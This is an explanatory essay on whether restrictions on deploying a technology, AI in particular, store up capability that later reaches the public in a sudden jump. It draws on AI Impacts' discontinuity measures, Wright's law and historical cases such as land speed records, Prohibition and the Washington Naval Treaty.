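# Do restrictions on deploying a technology store up capability that later arrives all at once?

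## What does it mean for a restriction to store up capability?

Governments and companies sometimes keep a technology out of public use while research on it continues. Regulators have done this with genetically modified crops, commercial drones and gene therapy, and safety rules and public opposition have held back nuclear power in many countries. Such a restriction can unintentionally store up capability, because laboratories keep improving the technology while the public can't use it. When the restriction ends, several years of progress reach the public at once, and people encounter a strong version without having had the chance to get used to weaker ones.

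The same worry now applies to AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of these two leading AI developers no longer think their companies' strongest internal models are safe to release. Those models will presumably have successors. How much capability would come out at once if the companies changed their minds, or if a government lifted a ban on release? To answer that, we first need to define "a lot at once", which is harder than it looks.

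### Frontier, release and uptake

The research frontier is what the best existing version of a technology can do, whether or not outsiders may use it. Released capability is what people outside the developing organisations can obtain and lawfully use. Uptake is how widely and intensively they use it.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists some of the things that "progress" in cotton ginning, the removal of seeds from cotton, could mean: the cotton a gin can clean per minute in a perfect laboratory, the cotton that users clean per day, and the number of gins in existence. Suppose a country bans gins, so that growers clean five pounds a day by hand, but lets one workshop keep experimenting. The workshop's best gin cleans 50 pounds a day until an engineer reshapes the teeth and it cleans 80. The research frontier has jumped, but the growers still clean five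 pounds. Some years later, the legislature repeals the ban and the workshop puts its gin on sale. Released capability jumps from five pounds to 80 at once, although the workshop has invented nothing that week and most growers, who cannot afford a gin, still clean cotton by hand. Then a bank starts lending against the next harvest, and half the growers buy a gin in a single season. Uptake jumps, although neither the machine nor the law has changed.

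In one example from AI, Anthropic published a system card (a technical and safety description) on 7 April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not then intend to release to the public because of the model's skill at cyberattack. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that only selected technology partners got access. The frontier of AI capability had therefore advanced without changing what nearly everyone could use.

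After release, capability can also rise in steps while its use grows smoothly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's programming tool, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The longest 0.1% of stretches went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across new model launches, whereas a jump at each launch would have suggested that the models' ability was the only cause. Length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a better model may finish the same job sooner. Still, the smooth increase is more consistent with users gradually learning to trust the tool than with users responding immediately to each improvement.

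### The gap that a restriction can widen

Latent capability is the gap between the research frontier and released capability. In the cotton example, it was 45 pounds a day before the engineer's improvement, 75 after it, and zero once the workshop began to sell. A restriction stores up capability when it makes this gap wider than it would otherwise be.

Even without restrictions, developers have some capability that the public does not yet have. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have used Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before their public release. Companies may also widen this gap for commercial reasons. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* expected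 developers to keep their largest models private and sell smaller, cheaper models trained to imitate them, partly to stop competitors from copying the originals. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. So if a government banned releases for two years, the ban would account for only part of the capability released when it ended.

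It helps to express the gap between the research frontier and released capability as time, by asking how long ago the frontier was where released capability is today. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the same method to compare models whose weights anyone can download with closed models that customers can reach only through the developer. Since January 2026, the downloadable models have lagged by four months on average, or eight points on Epoch's index of overall ability, which is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. This lag is not latent capability, because both groups are on the market.

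The size of the gap differs from person to person. In April 2026 it was much smaller for Anthropic's chosen partners than for the public. Restrictions are also subject to leakage, which is supply or use that escapes through other countries, illegal channels or exempt users. If a technology has leaked widely, there is less left to release when the law changes.

### When a step counts as a jump

When a ban ends, the number of lawful users jumps from zero. If that were enough to show that the ban had stored up capability, every repeal would show it and the claim would be trivial. AI Impacts sets aside measures that are bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and the number of lawful users on the day of a repeal belongs with them. The jump also can't be measured in years of earlier growth, because lawful use did not grow under the ban.

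A real test of whether a restriction stored up capability needs a quantity that was measured before the restriction and is still meaningful after it. This could be the best available version's performance, cost, or effects in the world. For example, it might be a crop's yield per hectare, the price of its seed, or the share of patients who recover after a medical treatment.

With such a quantity chosen, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) offers a way to measure a jump. It expresses the size of a step in years of progress at the earlier rate:

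size of the discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It uses "robust" only for discontinuities that, in a researcher's judgement, clearly break from a well-formed trend.

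When a trend grows by a constant percentage, a jump is measured in doublings rather than units. If ability doubles every five years, an eightfold jump is three doublings, or 15 years of progress. The size of a jump always depends on the trend assumed to precede it, and the choice can matter a good deal. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth keeps rising.

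The last term of the formula causes a particular problem for stored capability. Suppose the same technology is banned at 600 units for 20 years, while laboratories privately keep adding two units a year. On the day of repeal, the technology available to the public goes from 600 to 640 units. That gain is worth 20 years of progress, but the formula subtracts the 20 years that have elapsed and gives zero. AI Impacts accepts that its method records no discontinuity even if nothing happens for a century and then the century's expected progress comes all at once.

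That rule works for finding technologies that overshot their own trend, but it doesn't fit the worry about restrictions, which is that people would get 20 years of change in a day, even if the old trend predicted that change. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses a simpler definition that fits better. It defines the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement, with nothing subtracted. By that count, the repeal produces a jump of 20 years. Both figures are useful because together they distinguish a technology that returns to its old trend from one that overshoots it, but the simpler count is the one that measures what a restriction has stored.

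The plain count also has a ceiling. If laboratories keep to their old pace, a three-year ban can store at most three years of progress, plus any gap that existed when the ban began. A short ban will therefore rarely produce a step that reaches AI Impacts' ten-year mark unless research speeds up during the ban. That mark suits technologies with centuries of records, such as ships and bridges. In AI, Epoch measures the gap between rival groups of models in months, so a two-year step could matter a great deal and still not count as "moderate". Reporting the size of the step is more informative than reporting whether it reaches the mark.

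### Restricting use and restricting research

Only some restrictions store up capability, meaning that a better product is ready for release when they end. A deployment restriction does this because it forbids sale or use but allows research. For AI, the equivalent is a deployment pause, which halts the release or sale of AI systems but allows research and training to continue. The developer loses learning by doing, the improvement that comes only from building, selling and operating a technology. How much that loss matters varies by technology.

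A research ban stops the technology itself from advancing. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences imposed a temporary ban on all experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources (AI Impacts, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*). When a ban like that ends, nobody has an improved version ready. The technology may quickly reach the level it would have reached without the ban (catch-up), or it may advance at the old rate from where it stopped (resumption), which makes the delay permanent. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* places the truth for AI "somewhere in the middle" without specifying where.

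A training pause is a narrower research ban that halts the training of AI systems above some size or ability. Catch-up is more plausible in this case because chips, an important input, may keep getting faster and cheaper during the pause. Developers could then train far larger models when it ends than they could before it.

A government can also limit inputs, making computing power scarce or expensive without forbidding anyone to train or sell a model. This slows both the frontier and released capability, so little unreleased capability builds up. *Cruxes for overhang* treats a rise in the cost of computing as a clear case of a slowdown that does not lead to a later burst.

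Real rules do not always fit these types. AI developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a model may do months of useful work before any customer sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and distinguish it both from release to customers and from development, when the system does not yet do useful work. They found that AI rules in the United States and the European Union mostly apply when a company releases a system to outsiders. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only at that point. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do mention internal use, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A pause built on rules like these would stop releases to customers but let developers keep using their models internally.

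Latent capability includes only the part of a model's ability that outsiders cannot get, so internal use alone does not make a model part of it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work such as AI research inside the company, even when the public can use the same model.

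Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested nearly the reverse of a deployment pause. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, describes the proposal as requiring a laboratory to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help build a stronger one. That would slow progress at the frontier without restricting release. Patel would also require the laboratory to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it in this way, which would limit latent capability as well.

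### The meanings of "overhang"

Writers on AI often discuss stored capability under the name of overhang, and they use the word for several different gaps.

- In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* it means that enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software. The first such system would then soon have a great deal of company.
- *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, puts the weight on algorithms: a new method suddenly gets far more out of the hardware that people already own.
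- In the debate about pausing AI, hardware overhang usually means the room for rapid growth that builds up because computing power keeps improving while a rule holds back the training of larger models. *Cruxes for overhang* proposes to measure it by how many times larger the biggest training runs could quickly become.
- OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) speaks of a "capability overhang" between what AI systems can do and the value that people and businesses get from them. OpenAI's evidence is that its typical power user draws on seven times as much computing power as its typical user. Microsoft has published remarks that use the phrase in the same way. Anthropic's "deployment overhang" is a close relative, the difference between the independence that its models could handle and the independence that they exercise in practice.

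Each of these overhangs is an amount by which something could rise quickly if a limit were removed, but the limit differs each time. A deployment restriction limits release, so the overhang that matters is latent capability. Hardware overhang, as the pause debate uses the term, comes from pauses in training. If only release is forbidden, developers can still use each new generation of chips as it arrives, and the gains go into models that the public does not have. OpenAI's gap is between released capability and uptake, and repealing a law does little to close it, because the people who aren't using the technology are already allowed to. This gap can even soften a jump, since a large increase in released capability may reach the economy gradually if users take years to exploit it.

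## What has to happen for stored capability to come out in a jump?

A restriction ends in a jump only if several conditions hold, and if any of them is only partly met, the jump will be smaller or won't happen. Researchers must keep improving the technology while the public can't use it, and their results must still be usable when the restriction ends. Users must not have already obtained the improvements some other way. The restriction must end suddenly and fully. Finally, users must be able to put the released capability to use, or it will jump while daily life hardly changes.

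### Where the chain can break

Research often slows when nobody can sell the result. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that investment in young technologies depends on the hope of future profit, and that even a temporary ban makes investors doubt the profit will ever come. Venture capital may return quickly once the ban ends, but skilled workers take longer to replace, because students who expect a ban of more than a few years choose another field and experienced staff build careers elsewhere. A ban can also slow improvement in the technology's inputs. AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, and if they bought fewer, chipmakers would have less reason to improve them. Heninger offers all this as speculation, and it applies least to a company that has other income and firmly expects the ban to end.

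Results can also become unusable. In the 2000s the US agency that maintains nuclear warheads needed more of a material called Fogbank, but it had closed the factory that made it. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's audit office, found that the agency had kept few records and no longer knew how to make the material. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency replied that many of the experienced staff had retired, but that production had since resumed and the new material was at least as good as the old. The loss was temporary, but anyone counting on a ready supply of Fogbank would have had to wait. A trained AI model is less fragile, because a developer can store it as a file and run it again years later.

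The jump is smaller if people can get the capability another way before the restriction ends. Epoch AI estimates that downloadable AI models are about four months behind closed ones. Suppose a two-year deployment pause covered only closed models, while downloadable ones kept advancing at the same pace. When the pause ended, the public would be missing about four months of progress, not two years. A pause in one country has a similar weakness if foreign developers can sell there or domestic ones can move abroad.

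Governments seldom lift restrictions cleanly. The 1974 ban on recombinant DNA experiments lasted about a year, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with guidelines that prohibited some experiments and set conditions for others. Regulators later relaxed some of the guidelines, but Heninger notes that the rules are still stricter than before the ban. He expects most bans to outlive their planned end, because the coalition that won the ban still exists by then and the industry that opposed it has become poorer. Zach Freitas-Groff's study of state referendums decided by small margins, which Heninger cites, provides some evidence against so strong a view. The chance that such a policy was still in force fell to about 40% over a few decades and then levelled off. Many restrictions do end, then, but this figure doesn't show how abruptly they end.

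Some restrictions could end abruptly. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, lists several possible triggers: the restriction expires, a condition for lifting it is met, a court rules on it, or a government becomes alarmed by a rival's progress. An international agreement could also collapse. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries during which computing power keeps growing. A country that cheated late in the pause would need less time to reach the frozen frontier than one that cheated early, so its rival would have less time to respond and would need closer, costlier monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, has proposed a five-year US-Chinese pause. Gan's figures rest on assumed costs and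 benefits, but the mechanism would make a sudden end more likely the longer such a pause lasted.

A government can also prevent a jump by lifting a restriction in stages. Stein-Perlman recommends something similar for limits on training, which is to raise the limit gradually or replace it with safety tests instead of letting it expire.

The remaining step is for people to adopt the released capability. If they adopt it slowly, like the cotton growers who could not yet afford a gin, the effects of a jump in released capability spread out over time, but the jump itself is no smaller.

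### Catch-up and resumption

Suppose a technology scores 100 points in 2030 and has been gaining ten points a year. Without a restriction, it would reach 130 in 2033 and 150 in 2035. Now suppose a rule stops all progress from 2030 to 2033. On the catch-up path, the score stays at 100 for three years, jumps to 130 when the rule ends, and then gains ten points a year to reach 150 in 2035. On the resumption path, the score rises from 100 in 2033 at ten points a year and reaches only 120 in 2035. It stays three years behind where it would have been without the rule for as long as that pace lasts.

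Stein-Perlman sketches both paths for AI and a third between them, in which progress recovers part of the lost ground. Stein-Perlman thinks full catch-up is too simple a model of a training pause because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 arithmetic operations would go better if the same laboratory had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though nobody knows how much better. After a pause, the laboratory could afford the larger run but would lack the experience of the smaller one.

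The middle path need not include a jump. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. Computing power doubles every six months whether or not the laboratory does research, and research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used. If the laboratory stops its research for the first 12 months, it restarts with four times the computing power and twice the research speed. The next milestone still comes a full year late, but by Gan's equation the last one comes only about five months late, because the laboratory covers 18 months of progress in about 11, without a sudden leap. Losses of staff and practice, which the scenario leaves out, would push the path towards resumption.

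A deployment pause is different because stronger models already exist when it ends, so released capability can jump to the frontier in a day with no new training. The public returns fully to the old trend if research kept its pace during the pause. If research depended on sales and stalled without them, developers have little to release, and progress resumes from roughly where it stopped.

### A rough formula for the size of the jump

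A simple formula shows how these conditions combine. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real technology:

J = r × s × T − L

J is the size of the jump in released capability, measured in years of progress at the pre-restriction rate. T is the length of the restriction in years. The variable s is the pace of research during the restriction as a share of the earlier pace. It is 1 if nothing changes, above 1 if research speeds up, and negative if people lose skills faster than they gain them. L is the progress that has already leaked to users, and r is the share of the gap that comes out at once. Any gap that existed before the restriction adds its size in years to the total. If the total is below zero, J is zero.

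If research runs at 60% of its old pace during a three-year restriction, laboratories make 1.8 years of progress. If the government allows half of that progress to be released on the day the restriction ends, that is 0.9 years' worth. Users have already had 0.5 years' worth through leakage, so the jump is 0.4 years, or about five months.

| Case | T | s | r | L | J (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
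| Slower research, partial release, some leakage | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Full catch-up | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Research speeds up by half | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Skills decay | 3 | −0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Since r can't exceed 1 and L can't fall below zero, the jump is never larger than s × T plus any earlier gap. A restriction therefore can't store more than its own length's worth of progress unless research speeds up.

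A three-year pause would reach the ten-year mark only if research ran at more than three times its earlier pace and all the progress came out at once. A deployment pause of five years, the AI Futures Project's figure, would need research at twice the earlier pace. AI Impacts' own formula subtracts the elapsed years, so under it the three-year pause would need 13 years of progress.

Long restrictions also have the problem that s probably falls as T grows. Suppose research starts at its old pace and slows by 20% a year as people leave the field. Three years of restriction then store about 2.2 years of progress, ten years store about four, and no restriction, however long, would store as much as 4.5.

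Acceleration is the exception, and a serious one in AI. In the scenario behind Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, AI speeds up AI research so much that the first half of the progress toward systems that beat experts takes 15 months and the second half takes three. A deployment pause over those last three months would hold back as much progress as the previous 15 months had produced, so s would be 5 and J would be 1.25 years. Gan chose these numbers to fit a scenario, and no one has measured them. But with numbers like these, a short pause could produce a jump several times its own length that still fell far below the ten-year mark. A historical search for only ten-year jumps could therefore find none, even if every short restriction had stored all the progress it could.

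### What a technology loses when nobody makes or sells it

The formula treats s as a given, but a deployment restriction can itself lower s by ending learning by doing. Economists usually describe this learning with Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who noticed the pattern in aircraft factories in the 1930s:

cost per unit = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the number of units ever produced, B is a constant, and w sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−w), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives as the standard definition of the learning rate. Our World in Data puts the learning rate for solar panels at 20% over more than four decades, so w is about 0.32.

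Suppose a product costs $100 and has a learning rate of 20%, meaning its cost falls by 20% each time total output doubles. If output doubles every two years, the product costs about $51 after six years of unrestricted sale. If a ban instead stops production for those six years, and production is the only source of improvement, the product still costs $100 when the ban ends. The makers have no stored improvements to release and still have all three doublings ahead of them, so this is a case of resumption even though the ban never restricted research.

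Real products also improve through research and through advances in other industries, and it is hard to tell how much each source contributes. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a rule in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year did nearly as well, because output usually grows exponentially. If cost falls at a steady rate m and total output grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law with exponent w = m/g fits exactly the same data. The two rules give different predictions only when output stops growing exponentially, as it does under a ban. Progress then stops if it is driven by experience, but continues as before if it is driven by time.

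During the Second World War, military orders soared and then collapsed with the needs of the battlefield, so production experience did not rise steadily with time, and the effects of the two on costs could be separated. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, gathered American records on ships, aircraft, vehicles and more than 500 other military products. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend that continued regardless of experience. Taken at face value, this would put s at about 0.5 for a product that nobody is allowed to make, and a three-year ban would store at most a year and a half of progress.

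The 0.5 figure is only a rough estimate. Products varied widely around the average, and Lafond and colleagues could not separate what workers learned on the job from research that grew along with production. Laboratories could continue some of that research under a ban, so 0.5 may be too low. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) similarly argues that, for energy technologies, a curve based on output alone attributes savings from research to learning by doing.

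But experience can fade, and then the research frontier itself moves backwards. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied labour records for the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984, at between four and 42 a year. The 112th plane took only a sixth of the labour of the first, but labour per plane then rose again. Benkard found that only about 61% of the company's production experience survived from one year to the next, and attributed much of the loss to layoffs, staff turnover and seniority rules that repeatedly moved workers into new jobs. If the same rates held through a complete three-year halt, 23% of the experience would remain and each plane would need about two and a half times as much labour as before.

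Other economists doubt that companies forget so quickly. An article from the Minneapolis Fed, a branch of the US central bank, describes a study that compared costs before and after strikes at Lockheed and at the maker of the MD-80 airliner. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, apparently because supervisors and managers had kept working and still knew how to build the planes. But Lockheed's strike lasted only three months, and Benkard's own figures imply that a stop that short would raise labour per plane by about 8%. The strikes are therefore a weak test of what happens when a factory stands idle for years and its managers leave too.

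These studies concern physical goods, where much of the skill is in making each unit. Making another copy of an AI model takes almost no skill, so an AI developer would lose less of this kind of experience. It would still lose the revenue and user data that help fund and guide its research.

### What to ask of each historical case

Studying a past restriction starts with checking whether research continued under it. A law that permits research is weak evidence that it did, since the money and people may have left anyway. Budgets, field trials, patents and the number of people in the field are better evidence. If research dwindled, the case is evidence of how readily restrictions cause that, but not of what happens when a restricted technology keeps improving.

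We also need to know how the restriction ended. A repeal on a single day is a fair test of the claim, but issuing permits slowly or replacing a ban with costly licensing could release a large store of capability so gradually that no jump appears. We need to know, too, whether users were already getting the technology from abroad or under an exemption.

The measured trend in cost, yield or performance also helps distinguish catch-up from resumption. A sharp return to the old trend line is evidence of catch-up, while a line that runs parallel to the old one but years behind it is evidence of resumption. A rise in sales alone is evidence of neither, since people may have been waiting to buy.

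## Has a broad search of technological history found such jumps?

In a 2023 study for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a technology that had stopped improving and then quickly returned to its old trend line. He reported finding none.

Heninger was thinking of a training pause during which chips keep improving. He asked whether other technologies that depend heavily on one input, such as vehicles on engines or large structures on steel, had surged after a similar pause. He considered only pauses with an outside cause, such as a war or a regulation, because a technology that stalls on its own technical problems is a poor guide to policy.

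Most of the graphs came from two collections. One was AI Impacts' 21 case studies of possibly discontinuous progress, which mainly show the best performance achieved to date over time. The other was the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly give a product's average cost and the quantity produced over time. When a graph had the right shape, Heninger looked into the history behind it. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and then fully legalised.

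Many of the graphs had no clear trend to return to. Many others showed a pause, but growth afterwards was no faster than before. Sudden jumps were uncommon, and they more often followed accelerating growth than a standstill.

### Land speed records

The closest match was the land speed record. Between 1922 and 1939 it rose from 134 to about 369 miles per hour, or roughly 14 mph a year. Then the Second World War diverted industry to more urgent work. John Cobb reached 394 mph in 1947, and nobody went faster for 16 years. Michigan Public's *60 years ago, a jet-powered tricycle shattered the land speed record* (2024) recounts how Craig Breedlove passed 407 mph in 1963, using a jet engine salvaged from a fighter plane. He and his rivals had pushed the record above 600 mph by the end of 1965.

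That was about 14 years of progress at the pre-war rate in little more than two years. The record was still below the old trend, which would have reached about 730 mph by then.

Heninger's explanation is that the crucial input had kept improving. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, and at first only the armed forces had them. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. Once car builders had jet engines, they made much of the progress they had missed.

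The match is only partial, because the war ended 18 years before the surge began. The supply of engines changed shortly before 1963. The jet engine itself is the better example of stored capability, since it improved for years while most people could not buy it. But it reached civilians gradually, through airlines and military surplus, and nobody repealed a ban on it.

A sporting rule may have added to the delay. The main governing body for motor racing recognised only cars whose engines drove their wheels, so it refused to count Breedlove's 1963 run. It didn't agree to accept jet cars for the absolute record until December 1964. Jet cars had already passed 530 mph by then, so the rule change can't have started the surge.

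Heninger also points out that land speed matters little to the economy or to armies, and that even the most expensive record cars have cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. If land speed had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine earlier and the record would have risen more smoothly. The surge didn't last, and drivers have raised the record only four times since 1965, most recently to 763 mph in 1997. After an earlier standstill, from about 1906 to 1922, the record resumed rising at much the same rate as before.

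Even the surge looks modest by the usual measure of discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress if the whole history is treated as one straight line. If the history is split into several trends, it contains jumps of 12 and 13 years in 1964, but these depend on comparing the jet cars with the slow years just before them, when the record was rising by 1.8 mph a year. The 21 mph that Art Arfons added to the record on 5 October 1964 equals 12 years of progress at that rate, but only a year and a half at the pre-war rate.

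### Optical fibre, particle accelerators and alcohol

The graph for optical fibre looked most like the pattern Heninger was looking for. It showed how much data a fibre can carry multiplied by how far it can carry it. This measure grew steadily, stalled, jumped back to the old trend and then followed it for more than another decade. But no outside event caused the stall. Fibre technology advances in generations, and most needed one major design change. The fourth needed three changes to work together, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement.

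Progress in particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast. Physicists got smaller and smaller improvements from each design until somebody invented a better one. Lifting a restriction does not supply a missing invention, so neither case shows what happens when a restriction ends.

Alcohol is a better test in principle, because the United States banned it in 1920 and legalised it again in 1933. American industry became more efficient in those years, and producers in other countries kept making alcohol on a large scale. If these improvements had accumulated, drinks should have been cheaper to make after the ban than before. Heninger could not check this directly, because the earlier records list wholesale prices for particular goods while the later ones give total spending or output. He instead used consumption estimates from the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel, which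 show that Americans drank less after Prohibition than before.

This is weak evidence against a sharp fall in cost. Consumption measures uptake, which depends on incomes, taxes and habits as well as cost. The ban ended during the Great Depression, when many people had less to spend. Brewing and distilling were also old industries, with less room for rapid improvement than a young technology.

### Why Heninger expects jumps to be rare

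Heninger suggests several reasons for the lack of examples. One is that temporary restrictions tend to become permanent. Legislators and regulators are expected to respond to new problems with new rules, but they gain less from repealing old ones. Laws that expire automatically are uncommon, and even those may not expire. In the 2000s Congress passed tax cuts under President George W. Bush that were due to end after ten years, and in 2013 it made them permanent for people earning less than $400,000. Repeal is hard even for a party that campaigns on it. Republicans promised for years to abolish Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, but when they controlled the government the most they managed was to cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero.

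Heninger cites a study of close state referendums in which policies that survived the first few decades tended to last a century, including some that had become less popular.

When a ban ends, some of its restrictions often remain. The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research began as a request from the National Academy of Sciences, a private non-profit body that had no power to enforce it, but scientists complied. The Asilomar conference later replaced the pause with guidelines, and the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, required its grantees to follow them.

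Heninger's other explanations are that a field loses money and skilled workers during a ban, and that demand for its inputs weakens. He adds that even advocates of nuclear power, who want lighter regulation, hope to return to the costs of the 1960s rather than jump to the costs the old trend would have produced.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If bans drive away money and people, a pause that ended tomorrow would probably not produce a jump. But if jumps are rare because bans seldom end cleanly, there are few past cases to judge from, and a pause with a firm end date could still end in a jump. Heninger thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, but he still considers a burst plausible enough to worry about.

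### The navies after the Washington Treaty

Readers of the study suggested a counterexample from the 1930s. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy had agreed to limit their fleets in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty largely stopped the building of battleships, and the United States had to scrap 30 large warships it had built or planned. The treaty also capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers, but not the quality of their aircraft, which kept improving. It expired at the end of 1936. By one count, the US Navy then grew from about two million tons in 1940 to more than 11 million in 1945. On this account, the Americans had stored up the capability for naval air power, and their shipyards put it to use within a few years.

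Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies since 1865. They seemed to show a burst of this kind for the United States and possibly Italy, but not for the other great powers. A specialist in naval history then persuaded him not to trust the figures. They mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and some appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also argued that a navy's size depends mainly on how much a country chooses to spend on it, and that this spending follows the threat of war more than the state of technology.

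The timing supports him. The treaty had ended three years before the large expansion began, and the United States was preparing for a war that it then fought. Tonnage, like the number of cotton gins, is also a poor measure of stored capability, because it shows how many ships a navy had, not how good the best ones were. Better data may settle part of the dispute. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends similar naval records to 2025 and adds 20 variables, which could help researchers separate types of ship.

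The US Navy also seems to have used its improvements as it made them. In *Agents of Innovation* (2009), the historian John Kuehn describes advances that the navy made between the wars within the treaty's limits, and partly because of them. Reviewing the book, Pearlman (2010) is convinced by Kuehn's case that the treaty froze battleship construction and yet left the navy stronger by 1941. The limit on battleships seems to have pushed designers towards whatever the treaty still allowed, and the navy could use those improvements before the treaty lapsed.

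### Are computer chips an exception?

Another reader argued that most technologies are held back by a lack of research on them, whereas AI may be held back by computing power, which will get cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI. Heninger replied that a pause would shrink the market for AI chips and so slow their improvement. In the case of the land speed record, fast cars make up almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the standstill in car speeds did not affect engine development. But AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, so a long training pause would probably leave less room for catch-up than the record-breakers had.

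That reply is much weaker against a deployment pause, because developers would keep buying chips for as long as they could pay for them without revenue from new products.

Some readers also thought that Heninger had described several good examples and then dismissed them. He replied that he had shown only the nearest matches and had left out hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like a pause followed by a burst. But he doesn't report how many of those graphs contained a pause with an outside cause. His result would be strong evidence that such surges are rare if there were 50 such pauses and only one ended in a surge, but weak evidence if there were only three.

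### What the graphs could not show

Heninger looked for pauses in the progress of the technology itself, so few of his graphs could have shown a jump at the end of a ban that covered only sales.

If a government had banned the sale of fast cars in 1922 but let engineers keep racing them, the speed record would have kept rising without a pause or a jump, even if buyers went from slow cars to very fast ones on the day the ban ended. A graph of record performance follows the research frontier, so it can completely miss a change in released capability. A database of costs would probably have no entries for the years of the ban, because a product that nobody may sell has no market price and little or no output.

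Short restrictions are also hard to see on a graph that covers decades, because a two-year ban followed by a two-year jump could be lost among the ordinary ups and downs. The negative result is therefore fair evidence against a general tendency for paused technologies to catch up, but only weak evidence about products that were kept off the market while laboratories improved them. One reader suggested studying inputs whose patents had expired, since a sudden fall in their price might set off rapid progress in the products made with them. A patent's expiry would be closer to a lifted restriction than most of Heninger's cases.

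### How often technologies jump for any reason

Heninger took his 21 case studies from a wider investigation by AI Impacts, which gives a rough idea of how common sudden jumps are. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 32% contained at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of earlier progress, and ten events produced these jumps. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, so one would rarely occur by chance in the year a restriction ended.

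These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. A discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities* compares the result with a separate list of candidates. AI Impacts had studied eight of the technologies on that list and found large, clear jumps in three. But these eight also looked likely to contain jumps, and they were often broad fields containing many separate technologies, so the true rate for a single technology should be considerably lower. The figures also leave out the much smaller jumps that a short ban could produce.

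*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, which include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and an Egyptian pyramid. None of them followed the repeal of a law. Grace also found that jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to the product's overall usefulness. Top speed is also a single feature, which is another reason not to generalise from the land speed record.

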